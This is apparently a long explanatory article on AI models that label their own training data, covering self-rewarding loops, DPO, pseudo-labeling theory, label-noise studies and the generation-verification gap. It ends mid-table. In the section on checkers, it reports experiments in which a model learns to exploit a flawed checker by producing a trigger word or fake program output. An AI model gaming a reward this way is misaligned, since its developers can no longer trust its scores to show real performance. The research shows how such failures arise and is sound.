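# When AI models that label their own training data correct their errors, and when they compound them

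## How an AI model comes to label its own training data

A language model learns much of its behavior from labeled examples. The label may be a score, a verdict of right or wrong, or a mark showing which of two answers is better. Collecting labels from people is slow and expensive, so AI developers now have models produce many of them. In a *labeling loop*, a model labels a batch of data, developers train a model on those labels, and the trained model labels the next batch. One pass (generate, label, retrain) is a *round*. The loop has two roles, a *generator* that produces answers and a *judge* that evaluates them. In *self-rewarding* training, the same model plays both.

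A model that labels data slightly better than its predecessor can train a successor that labels better still. But a successor can also learn to mislabel the same cases as its predecessor, and then make further mistakes that build on those. Experiments have produced gains, plateaus and declines, and the question is what determines which occurs.

### One round, step by step

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes a loop of this kind run on Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2023. The model is weak by the standards of 2026, but the procedure is simple enough to follow in full.

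To start the loop, the researchers trained the base model on 3,200 human-written answers to instructions and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. They made the judging examples by having a model write a justification and a score for each answer, then keeping the output only where the resulting ranking agreed with a human ranking. The trained model is called M1.

A round then begins when a separate, fixed model writes a new prompt in imitation of earlier ones. M1 writes four answers, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. M1 is then instructed to grade each answer by adding up points for criteria such as relevance, completeness and clarity, to a maximum of five. It may give the same answer a 3 one time and a 4 the next, so it scores each answer three times and the researchers take the mean.

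Suppose the prompt asks why leaves turn red in autumn, and the four answers average 4.3, 3.7, 3.3 and 2.7. The top and bottom answers become a *preference pair*, a training example made of two answers to the same prompt with one marked better. The middle two are discarded, and if the best and worst scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair. M1 produced 3,964 pairs, and training on them turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and scored its own answers to new prompts, which produced 6,942 pairs, and training on those gave M3. Yuan and colleagues reported that both the answers and the judging improved over these rounds, and they expected the effect to level off in realistic settings.

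No person judged any of those pairs, but the model did not improve unaided. A fixed outside model wrote the prompts, and a second outside model, Anthropic's Claude 2, compared successive versions on 253 validation prompts every 200 training steps. The researchers used Claude 2's verdicts to decide when to stop training.

### What training on a preference pair does

The usual way to train on preferences had two stages. Developers fitted a separate reward model that predicts which answers people prefer, and then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimizes this quantity for each pair:

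loss = −log σ( β · [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

Here w is the winning answer and l is the losing one. π(w) is the probability the model in training gives the winning answer, and π₀(w) is its probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from before this training began. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference; Yuan and colleagues set it to 0.1. The loss falls as the winning answer gains probability relative to the losing one, with both measured against the reference.

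The loss uses the judge's ordering of the two answers but not the scores behind it, so a judge that scores every answer one point too high does no harm, while one that ranks the worse answer first does. The formula also has no term that measures whether the label is true. Rafailov and colleagues show that each pair's effect on the model is weighted. The weight starts at one half for every pair, then shrinks for pairs that the model already orders as the label does and grows for pairs that it orders the other way. This concentrates training on the model's mistakes when the labels are correct, but it also means that a false label has the most effect when the model had the order right.

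### From pseudo-labels to self-rewarding models

Engineers trained machines on the machines' own output long before language models existed. This practice is called self-training, and a *pseudo-label* is a label that a model assigns and that is then used in training as if it were true. *Probability of error of some adaptive pattern-recognition machines* (Scudder, 1965) analyzed a device that learns to detect an unknown, fixed pattern in noise. If a teacher tells the device when the pattern is present, it converges to the best possible detector. Scudder then replaced the teacher with the device's own output and derived its long-run error. Without a teacher, the device never becomes the optimal detector, but in any practical case it performs almost as well.

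Yarowsky (1995), in *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods*, applied the idea to language over many rounds and described concretely how labeling mistakes arise and get corrected. One task was to decide whether each of 7,538 uses of the word "plant" meant a living thing or a factory. Yarowsky began by labeling the 82 uses that occurred with "life" as living things and the 106 that occurred with "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabeled. From these examples a program learned further clues, such as "animal" for the first sense and "employee" for the second. It applied them to the unlabeled uses, kept the labels with the highest confidence, and learned again from the enlarged set. By the end, the original clue words were no longer at the top of the program's list of clues.

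Labels in this scheme were provisional. If later evidence lowered the program's confidence in a label below a threshold, the example became unlabeled again and could later get the other label. Yarowsky called the process "primarily self-correcting" because most uses of a word come with several clues to its sense, and the other clues tend to outweigh a misleading one. He also warned that a strong clue can become entrenched as a sign of the wrong sense. To dislodge such clues, he widened the stretch of text the program examined and randomly varied the confidence threshold.

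Across twelve words, the method reached 96.5% accuracy, against 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand labels. The comparison slightly favors self-training, because only the self-trained program used the rule that a word almost always keeps one sense throughout a document. Yarowsky had checked this rule against hand-tagged text, and the program applied it in every round to overturn stray labels. Without the rule, the self-trained program reached 95.5% at best, below the hand-trained classifier.

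*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) brought the step from human to machine preferences to language models. Human feedback methods typically used tens of thousands of human preference labels. The Anthropic researchers wanted to train an assistant to be harmless without any human labels of harm, so they wrote roughly ten principles in plain language. An assistant model produced two answers to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behavior, and a model then chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers combined these machine labels with human labels for helpfulness, trained a preference model on both, and used it as the reward in reinforcement learning. The preference model stayed fixed while the assistant learned from it. Two years later, Yuan and colleagues let the model that judged the answers change along with the model that generated them.

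Leading laboratories now describe similar arrangements. When Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) in January 2026, it wrote that Claude uses the document to construct training data, including "rankings of possible responses", and that such data can go into training future versions of Claude. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses a program to check answers where it can, as with code that must pass tests. For tasks that are hard to verify, the network that writes the answers also judges them against written criteria, and reinforcement learning trains it in both roles at once. People supply only a small and varied set of annotations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the resulting scores as highly robust but gives no error rate.

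Some researchers also have the model write the grading criteria. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an expensive external model at first researches each question and writes a rubric, a list of criteria for grading answers to it. In a variant, the model being trained takes over this job. Its rubrics in round t provide the reward for training the model of round t+1, which writes the next rubrics. A better model is expected to write better rubrics, within the limits of its reasoning capacity. But this loop would also carry flaws forward, because a rubric that omits a criterion rewards answers that neglect it, and the model trained on those answers writes the next rubric.

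### Random and systematic errors

Researchers check whether labels are improving by comparing them with *gold labels*, which they accept as correct either because the truth is known or because people have judged the case carefully. The error rate is the share of the loop's labels that differ from the gold labels. For a preference pair, an error means the judge marked the worse answer as better.

A *random error* is a labeling mistake that is independent from case to case, so averaging reduces it. A *systematic error* recurs on the same kind of case, so averaging doesn't remove it. In the example of the four answers about autumn leaves, if M1's score for an answer varies independently by about one point from reading to reading, the mean of three readings varies by only about 0.6 of a point (1 divided by the square root of 3). But if M1 also gives long answers half a point more than they deserve,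 every reading of a long answer includes that extra half point, and it stays in the mean however many readings are averaged.

Training resembles averaging because it fits one model to thousands of labels. Scattered mistakes pull the model in no consistent direction, but the model can learn a mistake that recurs. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) argues for testing judges inside a training run because optimization can amplify even small systematic biases in scoring.

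From here on, *self-correction* means a fall in the labels' error rate from one round to the next, measured against gold labels. (Elsewhere, the term often means a model revising a single answer when asked to.) *Compounding* means a rise in the error rate from round to round because each round trains on the last round's mistakes. A rise with another cause, such as harder prompts, doesn't count. To rule out harder prompts as the cause, a researcher must have each round's judge label the same fixed set of cases.

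### The error map

Write e(t) for the error rate of the labels in round t. The simplest description of a labeling loop is a rule that takes this round's error rate to the next round's:

e(t+1) = f(e(t))

The function f, the *error map*, represents the steps in between: training on the flawed labels, writing new answers and judging them. The labels improve where f(e) is below e, stay equally accurate where f(e) equals e, and get worse where f(e) is above e. The rules in this table are invented for illustration.

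| Error map | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(e) = 0.8e | 20% | 16% | 12.8% | 10.2% | 8.2% |
| f(e) = e | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| f(e) = 1.2e | 20% | 24% | 28.8% | 34.6% | 41.5% |
| f(e) = 0.05 + 0.5e | 20% | 15% | 12.5% | 11.3% | 10.6% |
| f(e) = 0.05 + 0.5e | 4% | 7% | 8.5% | 9.3% | 9.6% |

The last two rows apply the same rule to different starting error rates. Each round halves the existing errors and adds new ones amounting to 5% of the labels. These effects cancel at an error rate of 10%, so labels that start above that rate improve, quickly at first and then more slowly, while labels that start below it get worse until they approach 10%. Scudder's untaught machine similarly settles slightly short of the best attainable detector.

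Other maps have a tipping point. With f(e) = 5e², an error rate of 20% stays at 20%. A loop that starts at 18% goes to 16.2%, 13.1% and 8.6%, while one that starts at 22% goes to 24.2%, 29.3% and 42.9%. A small difference in the quality of the first labels therefore determines whether errors shrink or grow. The first round changes each error rate by only about two points, so it is hard to tell from that round alone how far apart the two loops will end.

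The map has several limitations. A set of labels with scattered mistakes will train a different successor from a set that repeats a single mistake, even if their error rates are the same. The function can also change between rounds as the prompts change or the model's answers become less varied. Developers can measure e only with gold labels, which they are short of when they turn to a labeling loop, and the loop's own scores can rise even as e rises.

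Researchers have proposed three conditions that should keep f(e) below e. The first is that judging is easier than generating, which lets a model select better answers than it typically writes. The resulting gain in average quality is called the *generation-verification gap*. However, a model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question may also lack the knowledge to notice that its answer is wrong. The second condition is that the judge errs on different cases from the generator, so it removes mistakes it would otherwise confirm. Models trained on similar data may share their mistakes, though, and in a self-rewarding loop the judge and the generator are the same network. The third is that new information enters each round, from a program's test results or a person's correction. This information also contains errors, and the next model trains on those as well.

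## Random and systematic labeling errors under repeated retraining

A model trained on noisy labels can be more accurate than the labels. Suppose annotators label 1,000 photographs of cats and mislabel a random 300 as dogs. Slit pupils then occur with the label "cat" 70% of the time, and a model that relies on features the cats share will answer "cat" for all 1,000. To reproduce the 300 mistakes, it would need a feature that distinguishes the mislabeled cats from the rest, and there is none because the mistakes are random. A large enough network can still memorize the mislabeled photographs one by one, which reduces its advantage over the labels.

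### Retraining on the model's own predictions

Das, Dhillon and colleagues (2025), in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy*, proved that a second round of training can add to this gain. Their setting has two classes, +1 and −1, with a gap between them. Each of n training examples is a list of d numbers, and each label is flipped independently with probability p, which is below one half. The first model is a simple average:

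θ₀ = (1/n) · Σ ŷᵢ xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an example and ŷᵢ is its noisy label. The model classifies a new example x by the sign of its inner product with θ₀. Correct labels move the average toward the true direction and flipped labels move it back, so a fraction (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p of the signal remains. The number of examples needed grows as 1/(1 − 2p)². With p = 0.4, the remaining fraction is 0.2 and the model needs about 25 times as many examples as with clean labels. Das and colleagues show that no other classifier can avoid this dependence.

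The model then relabels its whole training set, and the researchers compute the same average from the new labels alone. They prove that the second model is more accurate than the first if p is close enough to one half and n lies between roughly d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², ignoring a logarithmic factor and constants that depend on the data. The upper limit may be an artifact of the proof. The lower limit exists because, with fewer examples, the first model's labels are no better than the ones it received. A wide gap between the classes also helps, because the model can then correct wrong labels on examples far from the boundary. In one simulation with well-separated classes, retraining raised test accuracy from 89% to 97.67%. With the same noise and number of examples but a narrow gap, retraining did not improve accuracy.

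Das and colleagues also retrained image classifiers on labels that they had partly randomized to protect privacy. They compared retraining on all the model's predictions with retraining only on the images where the prediction matched the given label.

| | CIFAR-10, heavy noise | CIFAR-10, light noise | CIFAR-100, light noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given labels correct | 32.6% | 76.7% | 68.1% |
| Model's labels correct | 59.3% | 89.3% | 66.5% |
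| Model's labels correct where both agree | 76.2% | 95.9% | 94.8% |
| Test accuracy, first model | 57.8% | 85.2% | 55.8% |
| Test accuracy, retrained on all predictions | 60.1% | 86.7% | 57.0% |
| Test accuracy, retrained where both agree | 63.8% | 87.7% | 59.5% |

Under heavy noise, the two sets of labels agreed on only 31% of the images, yet training on this subset produced the best model. In the CIFAR-100 column, retraining on all of the model's labels helped a little even though they were slightly worse than the given ones, which doesn't fit the simple explanation. The experiments also show that memorization lowers test accuracy. At a higher noise level on CIFAR-100, a larger network's first model reached 37.5%, compared with 44.5% for a smaller one.

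Retraining also changes the kind of mistake in the labels. In the proof, every given label is equally likely to be wrong, whereas the first model's labels are wrong mainly for examples near the boundary between the classes. A loop that starts with random errors therefore has systematic errors from its second round on, even if it has fewer errors overall.

### Combining given labels with predictions

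Retraining on predictions alone throws away the given labels, which still contain some information. Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, derived the best way to combine the two when labels are flipped independently at a known rate p. For each example, they calculate the probability P that the true label is +1:

log( P / (1 − P) ) = ŷ · log( (1 − p) / p ) + c · y + log( π₊ / π₋ )

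The given label ŷ is +1 or −1, y is the model's score for the example, and c is a scaling factor that the theory fixes for each round. The shares of the two classes are π₊ and π₋. The next model trains on the target 2P − 1, which is near +1 or −1 when the evidence is strong and near 0 when it conflicts. The given label contributes 2.2 to the sum at a flip rate of 10%, but only 0.2 at 45%, where a confident prediction easily outweighs it.

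The researchers adapted this rule to train a single layer on top of an existing image network, with 45% of the labels flipped. The first models reached 64.6% accuracy at recognizing pneumonia in medical images and 58.1% at telling pho from ramen.

| Labels used for retraining | Pneumonia, 1 round | Pneumonia, 10 rounds | Pho or ramen, 1 round | Pho or ramen, 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 67.2% | 68.1% | 61.3% | 62.6% |
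| Only where both agree | 68.3% | 70.0% | 63.6% | 64.9% |
| Weighted combination | 65.1% | 71.4% | 60.5% | 76.6% |

The weighted combination was the worst choice after one round and the best after ten. Its lead on pneumonia was smaller than the variation between the three runs averaged for each result, but its lead on the noodle soups was clear.

Javanmard and colleagues also found that, in their equations, every round of retraining helps a model whose quality is below a certain level, but a model that starts well above that level gets worse. A model might start that high because it first learned from better labels than the ones now in use. The invented error map behaves the same way, settling at 10% whether the error starts higher or lower.

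### How retraining loses signal

Retraining can go on for too many rounds even when the errors in the first labels are purely random. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) analyzes this process exactly for linear regression, where labels are numbers and the true label is a weighted sum of the input's features. The first model learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the current model labels a fresh set of inputs, and a new model learns from those labels alone.

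Test error R is the expected squared difference between the model's prediction and the true value for a new input. It is the sum of a systematic part B and a stochastic part V:

R(t) = B(t) + V(t)

B(t) = r² s · ( 1 − ( s / (s+τ) )^(t+1) )²

V(t) = V(t−1) / (1+τ) + τ r² · s^(2t+1) / (s+τ)^(2t+2)

V(0) = σ² / τ + τ s r² / (s+τ)²

The symbols have these meanings:

- t is the number of retraining rounds, with t = 0 for the model trained on the noisy labels.
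- s is the variance of the inputs along one special direction, the "spike". In every other direction the variance is 1.
- r² is the strength of the signal. The true rule depends on the input only through its position along the spike, and r is the slope.
- σ² is the variance of the noise in the first labels. (It has nothing to do with the logistic function σ in the DPO loss.)
- τ is the number of features divided by the number of examples per round, minus 1. With τ = 1, there are twice as many features as examples.

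The formulas describe the limit of very many features and examples. Because there are more features than examples, many models fit the labels perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest weights. This removes any part of the previous model that the new inputs don't reveal. Inputs vary so much along the spike that almost any sample reveals the signal, and a fraction s/(s+τ) of it survives each fit. The noise is scattered over all the other directions, so each fit removes much more of it, and the squared error it causes is multiplied by 1/(1+τ). The last term in V(t) is the random error added by drawing a new sample.

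With s = 25, τ = 1, r² = 1 and σ² = 4, each round keeps 96% of the signal and halves the inherited stochastic error:

| Retraining rounds t | Systematic part B | Stochastic part V | Total error R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 4.037 | 4.074 |
| 1 | 0.142 | 2.053 | 2.195 |
| 2 | 0.308 | 1.058 | 1.366 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.558 | 1.085 |
| 4 | 0.793 | 0.306 | 1.099 |
| 5 | 1.099 | 0.178 | 1.277 |

The total error is lowest at t = 3. By then most of the noise is gone, and further rounds mainly erase signal. At t = 10 the error is 3.11, and from t = 13 on the model is worse than the initial model. As t grows, the error approaches r²s = 25, the error of a model that predicts zero for every input.

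The best number of retraining rounds depends on how noisy the first labels are. If they had no noise (σ² = 0), the error in this example would rise from 0.07 to 0.19 in the first round, so it would be best not to retrain. The U shape also requires the signal to fade more slowly than the noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions (s = 1), the two fade at the same rate, and the error either falls every round or rises every round. With τ = 1, it falls if σ² is more than half of r².

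To find the bottom of the curve without gold labels, Wu and colleagues estimate the error from the original noisy labels, with a correction for the fact that the first model has already fitted them. They prove that with enough data their estimate approaches R(t) + σ². The extra σ² is the same in every round, so it doesn't move the minimum.

The same pattern appeared in a neural network. The researchers corrupted 40% of the labels on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a classifier on them. In each of up to four further rounds, they trained a new network from scratch on fresh images labeled by the previous one. Test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% after two rounds, then rose to 45.0%. Because each network labels the next one's training images, its test error also indicates how accurate those labels are. The loop therefore corrected its errors for two rounds and then began to compound them. With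 80% of the labels corrupted, test error fell throughout.

In this analysis, the part of the error that grows with retraining is lost signal. The first labels contain no systematic error, since their noise averages to zero for every kind of input. If the first labels instead followed a slightly wrong rule plus noise, Wu and colleagues' equations would still apply, with the wrong rule in place of the true one. Retraining would then remove the noise but preserve the wrong rule as well as it would have preserved the true one. Their stopping method would not detect the bias, because it measures error against the same biased labels.

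### When correct neighbors can fix a wrong label

If the annotators label every white cat among the 1,000 cats as a dog, white fur predicts the label "dog". A model that learns this pattern repeats the mistake when it labels new photographs.

Whether a loop can recover from such a mistake depends partly on how the mislabeled cases relate to the others. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that learns both to match a set of pseudo-labels and to give the same answer to neighboring examples. Two examples are neighbors if small alterations, such as shifting an image slightly, can make them coincide.

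Suppose the trained model repeats the labeler's mistakes on some group of examples. Since it gives neighboring examples the same label, it must also mislabel the group's neighbors. If enough of those neighbors have correct labels, the model contradicts more labels than it would if it got the group right. The model that best fits the labels therefore corrects the mistakes, even though nothing in the training data marks which labels are wrong.

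The proof requires three conditions. The labeler must be wrong on less than a third of every class. Any small set of examples within a class must have a neighborhood more than three times its own size, a property called *expansion*. And neighbors must rarely belong to different classes; μ bounds the share of examples that a small alteration can carry into another class. Under these conditions:

new error ≤ 2/(c−1) · old error + 2c/(c−1) · μ

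Here c is the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the worst class's error rate. Suppose 10% of the labels in every class are wrong, the expansion factor is 6, and μ is 0.5%. The new error is then at most 5.2%. Applying the bound again gives 3.3%, and with further rounds it levels off at 2% if the conditions continue to hold. At c = 3 the first factor equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees improvement.

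The white cats can violate the expansion condition. If no small alteration turns a white cat into a tabby, the mislabeled group has no neighbors outside itself, so there are no correct labels nearby to outweigh the wrong ones. Randomly changing the fur color in training images would connect the two groups. Wei and colleagues note that stronger alterations enlarge the neighborhoods and improve the bound. In Yarowsky's program, the multiple clues to each word's sense connected cases in a similar way. Paraphrases might do the same for written answers, but the proof covers only classification.

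Repeated training can entrench a wrong label when nothing contradicts it. A network that trains on its own wrong predictions becomes more confident in them and harder to correct later, a problem known as *confirmation bias*. In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in an image classifier that updated its pseudo-labels after every pass through the data. With 4,000 true labels, its error on CIFAR-10 was 11.4%. The error fell to 7.2% when the researchers trained it on blends of two images, with the labels blended in the same proportion, which makes a network less confident in its predictions.

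When Arazo and colleagues cut the number of true labels to 500, blending still left an error of 32.1%. A training batch of 100 images then contained about one true label, so the network was trained almost entirely on its own predictions. They reduced the bias further by including a minimum number of true labels in every batch.

### Mistakes that a model can learn to trigger

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker is a fast version of the labeling loop. The model writes answers, the checker marks them right or wrong, and the model learns from the marks before it writes more. Even if the checker never changes, its error rate can rise as the model writes more of the kinds of answers that the checker gets wrong.

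*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares random with content-dependent errors by training two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The researchers knew every correct answer, so they could insert chosen errors into the verdicts on the models' answers and measure the effect.

Moderate random errors slowed learning but left the final accuracy about the same. So did one content-dependent error, in which the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The model stopped using the mark and then learned normally. Accepting answers that were only close to correct did lasting damage, because the model learned to produce them. By about step 50 the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so its verdicts no longer distinguished good answers from bad ones, and accuracy stalled.

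In two further runs, the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports accuracies of 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python". A model can start with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic correctly, but with "python" as the trigger, the model learned to write something that looked like a program, followed by an arbitrary number as the program's output. Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can occur even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start, so one can't predict the outcome from the initial error rate alone.

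Tolerance for random errors also has limits. In the theory that Gupta and Joshi describe, random errors multiply the learning signal by 1 minus the rate of false acceptances minus the rate of false rejections. If both rates equal p, the multiplier is 1 − 2p, as in the analysis by Das and colleagues. In one experiment they cite, the model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with reversed verdicts on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where the theory predicts only slower learning.

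### Preference labels over several rounds

Random errors in preference labels also do gradual damage. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that reward models scored 80.4% on a standard test when 25% of the labels were random, 72.2% when 75% were, and 53.2%, close to chance, when all were. Consistent errors can do more harm. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a program to predict human ratings from the scores of several judges. Erratic ratings harmed its predictions less than ratings that were consistently too high or too low. A uniform shift matters there because the program predicts the ratings themselves, but it would cancel out in a preference pair.

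A shift that favors one kind of answer doesn't cancel out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers annotators whose condition at work affects their judgment on certain kinds of prompts. In its example, the share of labels favoring one of two answers rises from 50% to 53%. The DPO loss can magnify this small shift. If 53% of the labels on a pair favor one answer, the loss is lowest when the model's odds of giving that answer over the other have grown by a factor of (53/47)^(1/β). With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, the factor is 3.3. If the two answers were equally likely before, the model now gives the favored one 77% of the time when it gives either one.

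If the trained model becomes the reference for the next round and the labels still favor the same answer 53% of the time, the model's preference for that answer over the other rises to 92% after the second round and 97% after the third. These figures assume that each round trains until the loss reaches its minimum, but real runs usually stop earlier. A constant bias in the labels can therefore have a growing effect on the model. Random flips on a pair of equally good answers leave the labels split evenly and cause no such drift. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that errors can accumulate when DPO updates its reference model each round, and notes that methods for handling noisy preferences mostly address a single round.

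Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested several rounds of retraining with realistic labeling errors. Small language models wrote example answers and judged pairs of answers to train larger models on tasks that included school mathematics and database queries. The researchers expected the small models' errors to be mostly systematic, because they arise from failures of reasoning. Larger models trained on the small models' answers were still more accurate than the small models.

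The preference rounds that followed improved accuracy little or not at all, and sometimes lowered it. When the researchers replaced the small judge in the mathematics task with one that always picked the better answer, the same starting model improved. With the unreliable judge, a low β let the model change a lot, and it learned to give answers that the judge wrongly preferred. A high β prevented this but also kept the model from unlearning the errors in its first training set.

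Ye and colleagues got better results from the same unreliable judge by asking it whether a model-written answer should replace the existing answer in the training set. They then trained a new model on the revised set and repeated the process, rather than continually training one model on the judge's preferences. Accuracy improved from round to round, and the method also outperformed DPO when human workers under time pressure supplied the answers and judgments. The experiment compares reliable with unreliable judges rather than systematic with random errors, so it doesn't show how much of DPO's failure came from the errors being systematic.

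Labels are hard to clean before training when mistakes depend on content. Many correction methods assume that every label of a given class is equally likely to be wrong. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) observes that mistakes in preference data concentrate on complex or ambiguous prompts. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) addresses this by training a network to estimate how likely each pair's label is to have been reversed.

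Correcting for label noise can be worse than doing nothing if the method assumes the wrong kind of noise. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested a leading noise-resistant method on simulated control tasks in which labeling mistakes depended on features of the behavior being compared. In most settings, a method with no noise correction performed better. A likely reason is that noise filters look for labels that don't fit the patterns in the data, and mistakes that recur on the same kind of case form a pattern themselves. Li and colleagues found that language models' mistakes in labeling preferences have characteristics similar to this feature-dependent noise.

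## When judging an answer is easier than producing it

A model can improve by training on its own judgments, even if it makes systematic mistakes in judging, as long as it accepts good answers more often than bad ones. A language model answers the same question well on some attempts and badly on others. If it can identify the better attempts, developers can train it on those alone, without supplying correct answers, and its typical answer moves toward what used to be its best.

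There are good reasons to expect judging an answer to be easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a large number takes a lot of computation, while checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. A model writing an answer may produce hundreds of words and can go wrong at any of them, but to judge the answer it only has to choose between two options. People also often recognize a name they couldn't recall.

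### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this argument into a quantity that researchers can measure. Let J be the average quality of a model's answers. On a mathematics test, where an answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't, J is the accuracy. The judge scores a batch of answers, and the researchers keep those that reach a threshold. (More generally, they give each answer a weight that depends on its score.) The generation-verification gap is then:

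gap = J(reweighted generator) − J(generator)

The reweighted generator is an imaginary model that produces only the kept answers.

Suppose a model writes ten answers to one question and four of them are correct, so that J is 40%. Here is what five imperfect judges would do with them:

| Judge | Correct answers kept (of 4) | Wrong answers kept (of 6) | Correct verdicts (of 10) | Accuracy of kept answers | Gap in points |
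|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 7 | 60% | +20 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 7 | 57% | +17 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 7 | 100% | +60 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 5 | 40% | 0 |
| E | 3 | 5 | 4 | 37.5% | −2.5 |

Judges A, B and C have the same error rate, but their gaps range from 17 to 60 points. Judge C does best because it rejects every wrong answer, though it also rejects three correct ones, which leaves less data to train on. Judge D keeps half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones, so the share of correct answers stays the same.

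In general, if a share p of the answers is correct, and the judge keeps a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, the gap works out to:

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / ( pa + (1 − p)b )

The gap is positive whenever a is larger than b and the answers include both right and wrong ones. If p is 0 or 1, the judge has nothing to choose between. Overall accuracy therefore doesn't determine how much a judge can help. A model with 40% accuracy can gain a lot from a good judge if it answers each question correctly on 40% of its attempts, but nothing if it always gets the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong.

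After the selection, the developers train the model to imitate the kept answers. If the trained model's average quality falls short of theirs by at most ε, then:

J(new model) − J(old model) ≥ gap − ε

With judge A and a training error of 3 points, the new model reaches at least 57%. This guarantee holds for one round, on questions like those in the training data. It covers the new model's answers but not its verdicts, so the labels in the next round could still be worse.

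Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to judging. When Song and colleagues trained two mid-sized models on the answers they had selected, accuracy rose by more than the gap, because the models had also learned to write the final answer in the format the test required. Measuring the gap before any training avoids this confusion.

### Single-round measurements

Song and colleagues measured the gap for 21 base models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, all released in 2023 and 2024. (A base model has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions.) Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and judged each answer once. These are the results for the four Qwen-2 models, with gaps in percentage points:

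| Qwen-2 model | School math: accuracy | Gap | Trivia: accuracy | Gap | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.2% | +0.6 | 6.5% | −0.1 | 0.7% | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8% | +2.8 | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4% | +2.0 | 29.1% | +0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 81.7% | +2.1 | 41.5% | +0.3 | 8.8% | +17.0 |

For the math column, the judge wrote a short justification and then a score from 1 to 10, and the researchers kept answers that scored at least 8. Most models gained a few points this way. The gap did not grow steadily with model size, partly because a model that already gets 82% right has little left to gain. So the researchers also computed a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score. For the four models in the table, it was 1.6%, 10.0%, 13.7% and 14.3%. Across model families, it generally rose with the amount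 of pretraining computation, roughly following its logarithm. But the pattern depended on how the model judged, and it disappeared in the chat versions of the Qwen models.

Song and colleagues conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves, but their results are mixed. When the three weakest models justified their verdicts in writing, the gap was always below 0.8 points. But two of the three gained between 2 and 5 points under some versions of a simpler method, in which the researchers measured the probability that the model assigned to the word "Correct".

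On trivia, no model's accuracy rose by as much as one point, and many models became less accurate. They had plenty of room to improve, since they answered only 6% to 46% of the questions correctly. The researchers think this happened because a model has either learned a fact or not, and checking its answer adds no knowledge.

Sudoku gave the most uneven results. On 4-by-4 puzzles, only a few of the largest models gained from judging their own solutions. Judging raised accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8% for Qwen-2 72B and from 1.7% to 7.2% for Llama 3.1 70B, but the equally large Llama 2 and Llama 3 models became slightly less accurate. Even for Qwen-2 72B, about three quarters of the solutions it accepted were wrong, so a labeling loop that relied on its judgments would train mostly on incorrect solutions.

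In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) carried out the training step and compared a model's own verdicts with true labels. They used logic puzzles in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. Each Gemma 3 model judged its own solutions several times, and the researchers formed preference pairs from the solutions on which a clear majority of its verdicts agreed. They trained the models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with up to eight.

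| Model | Before training | After one round on its own verdicts | After one round on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% |

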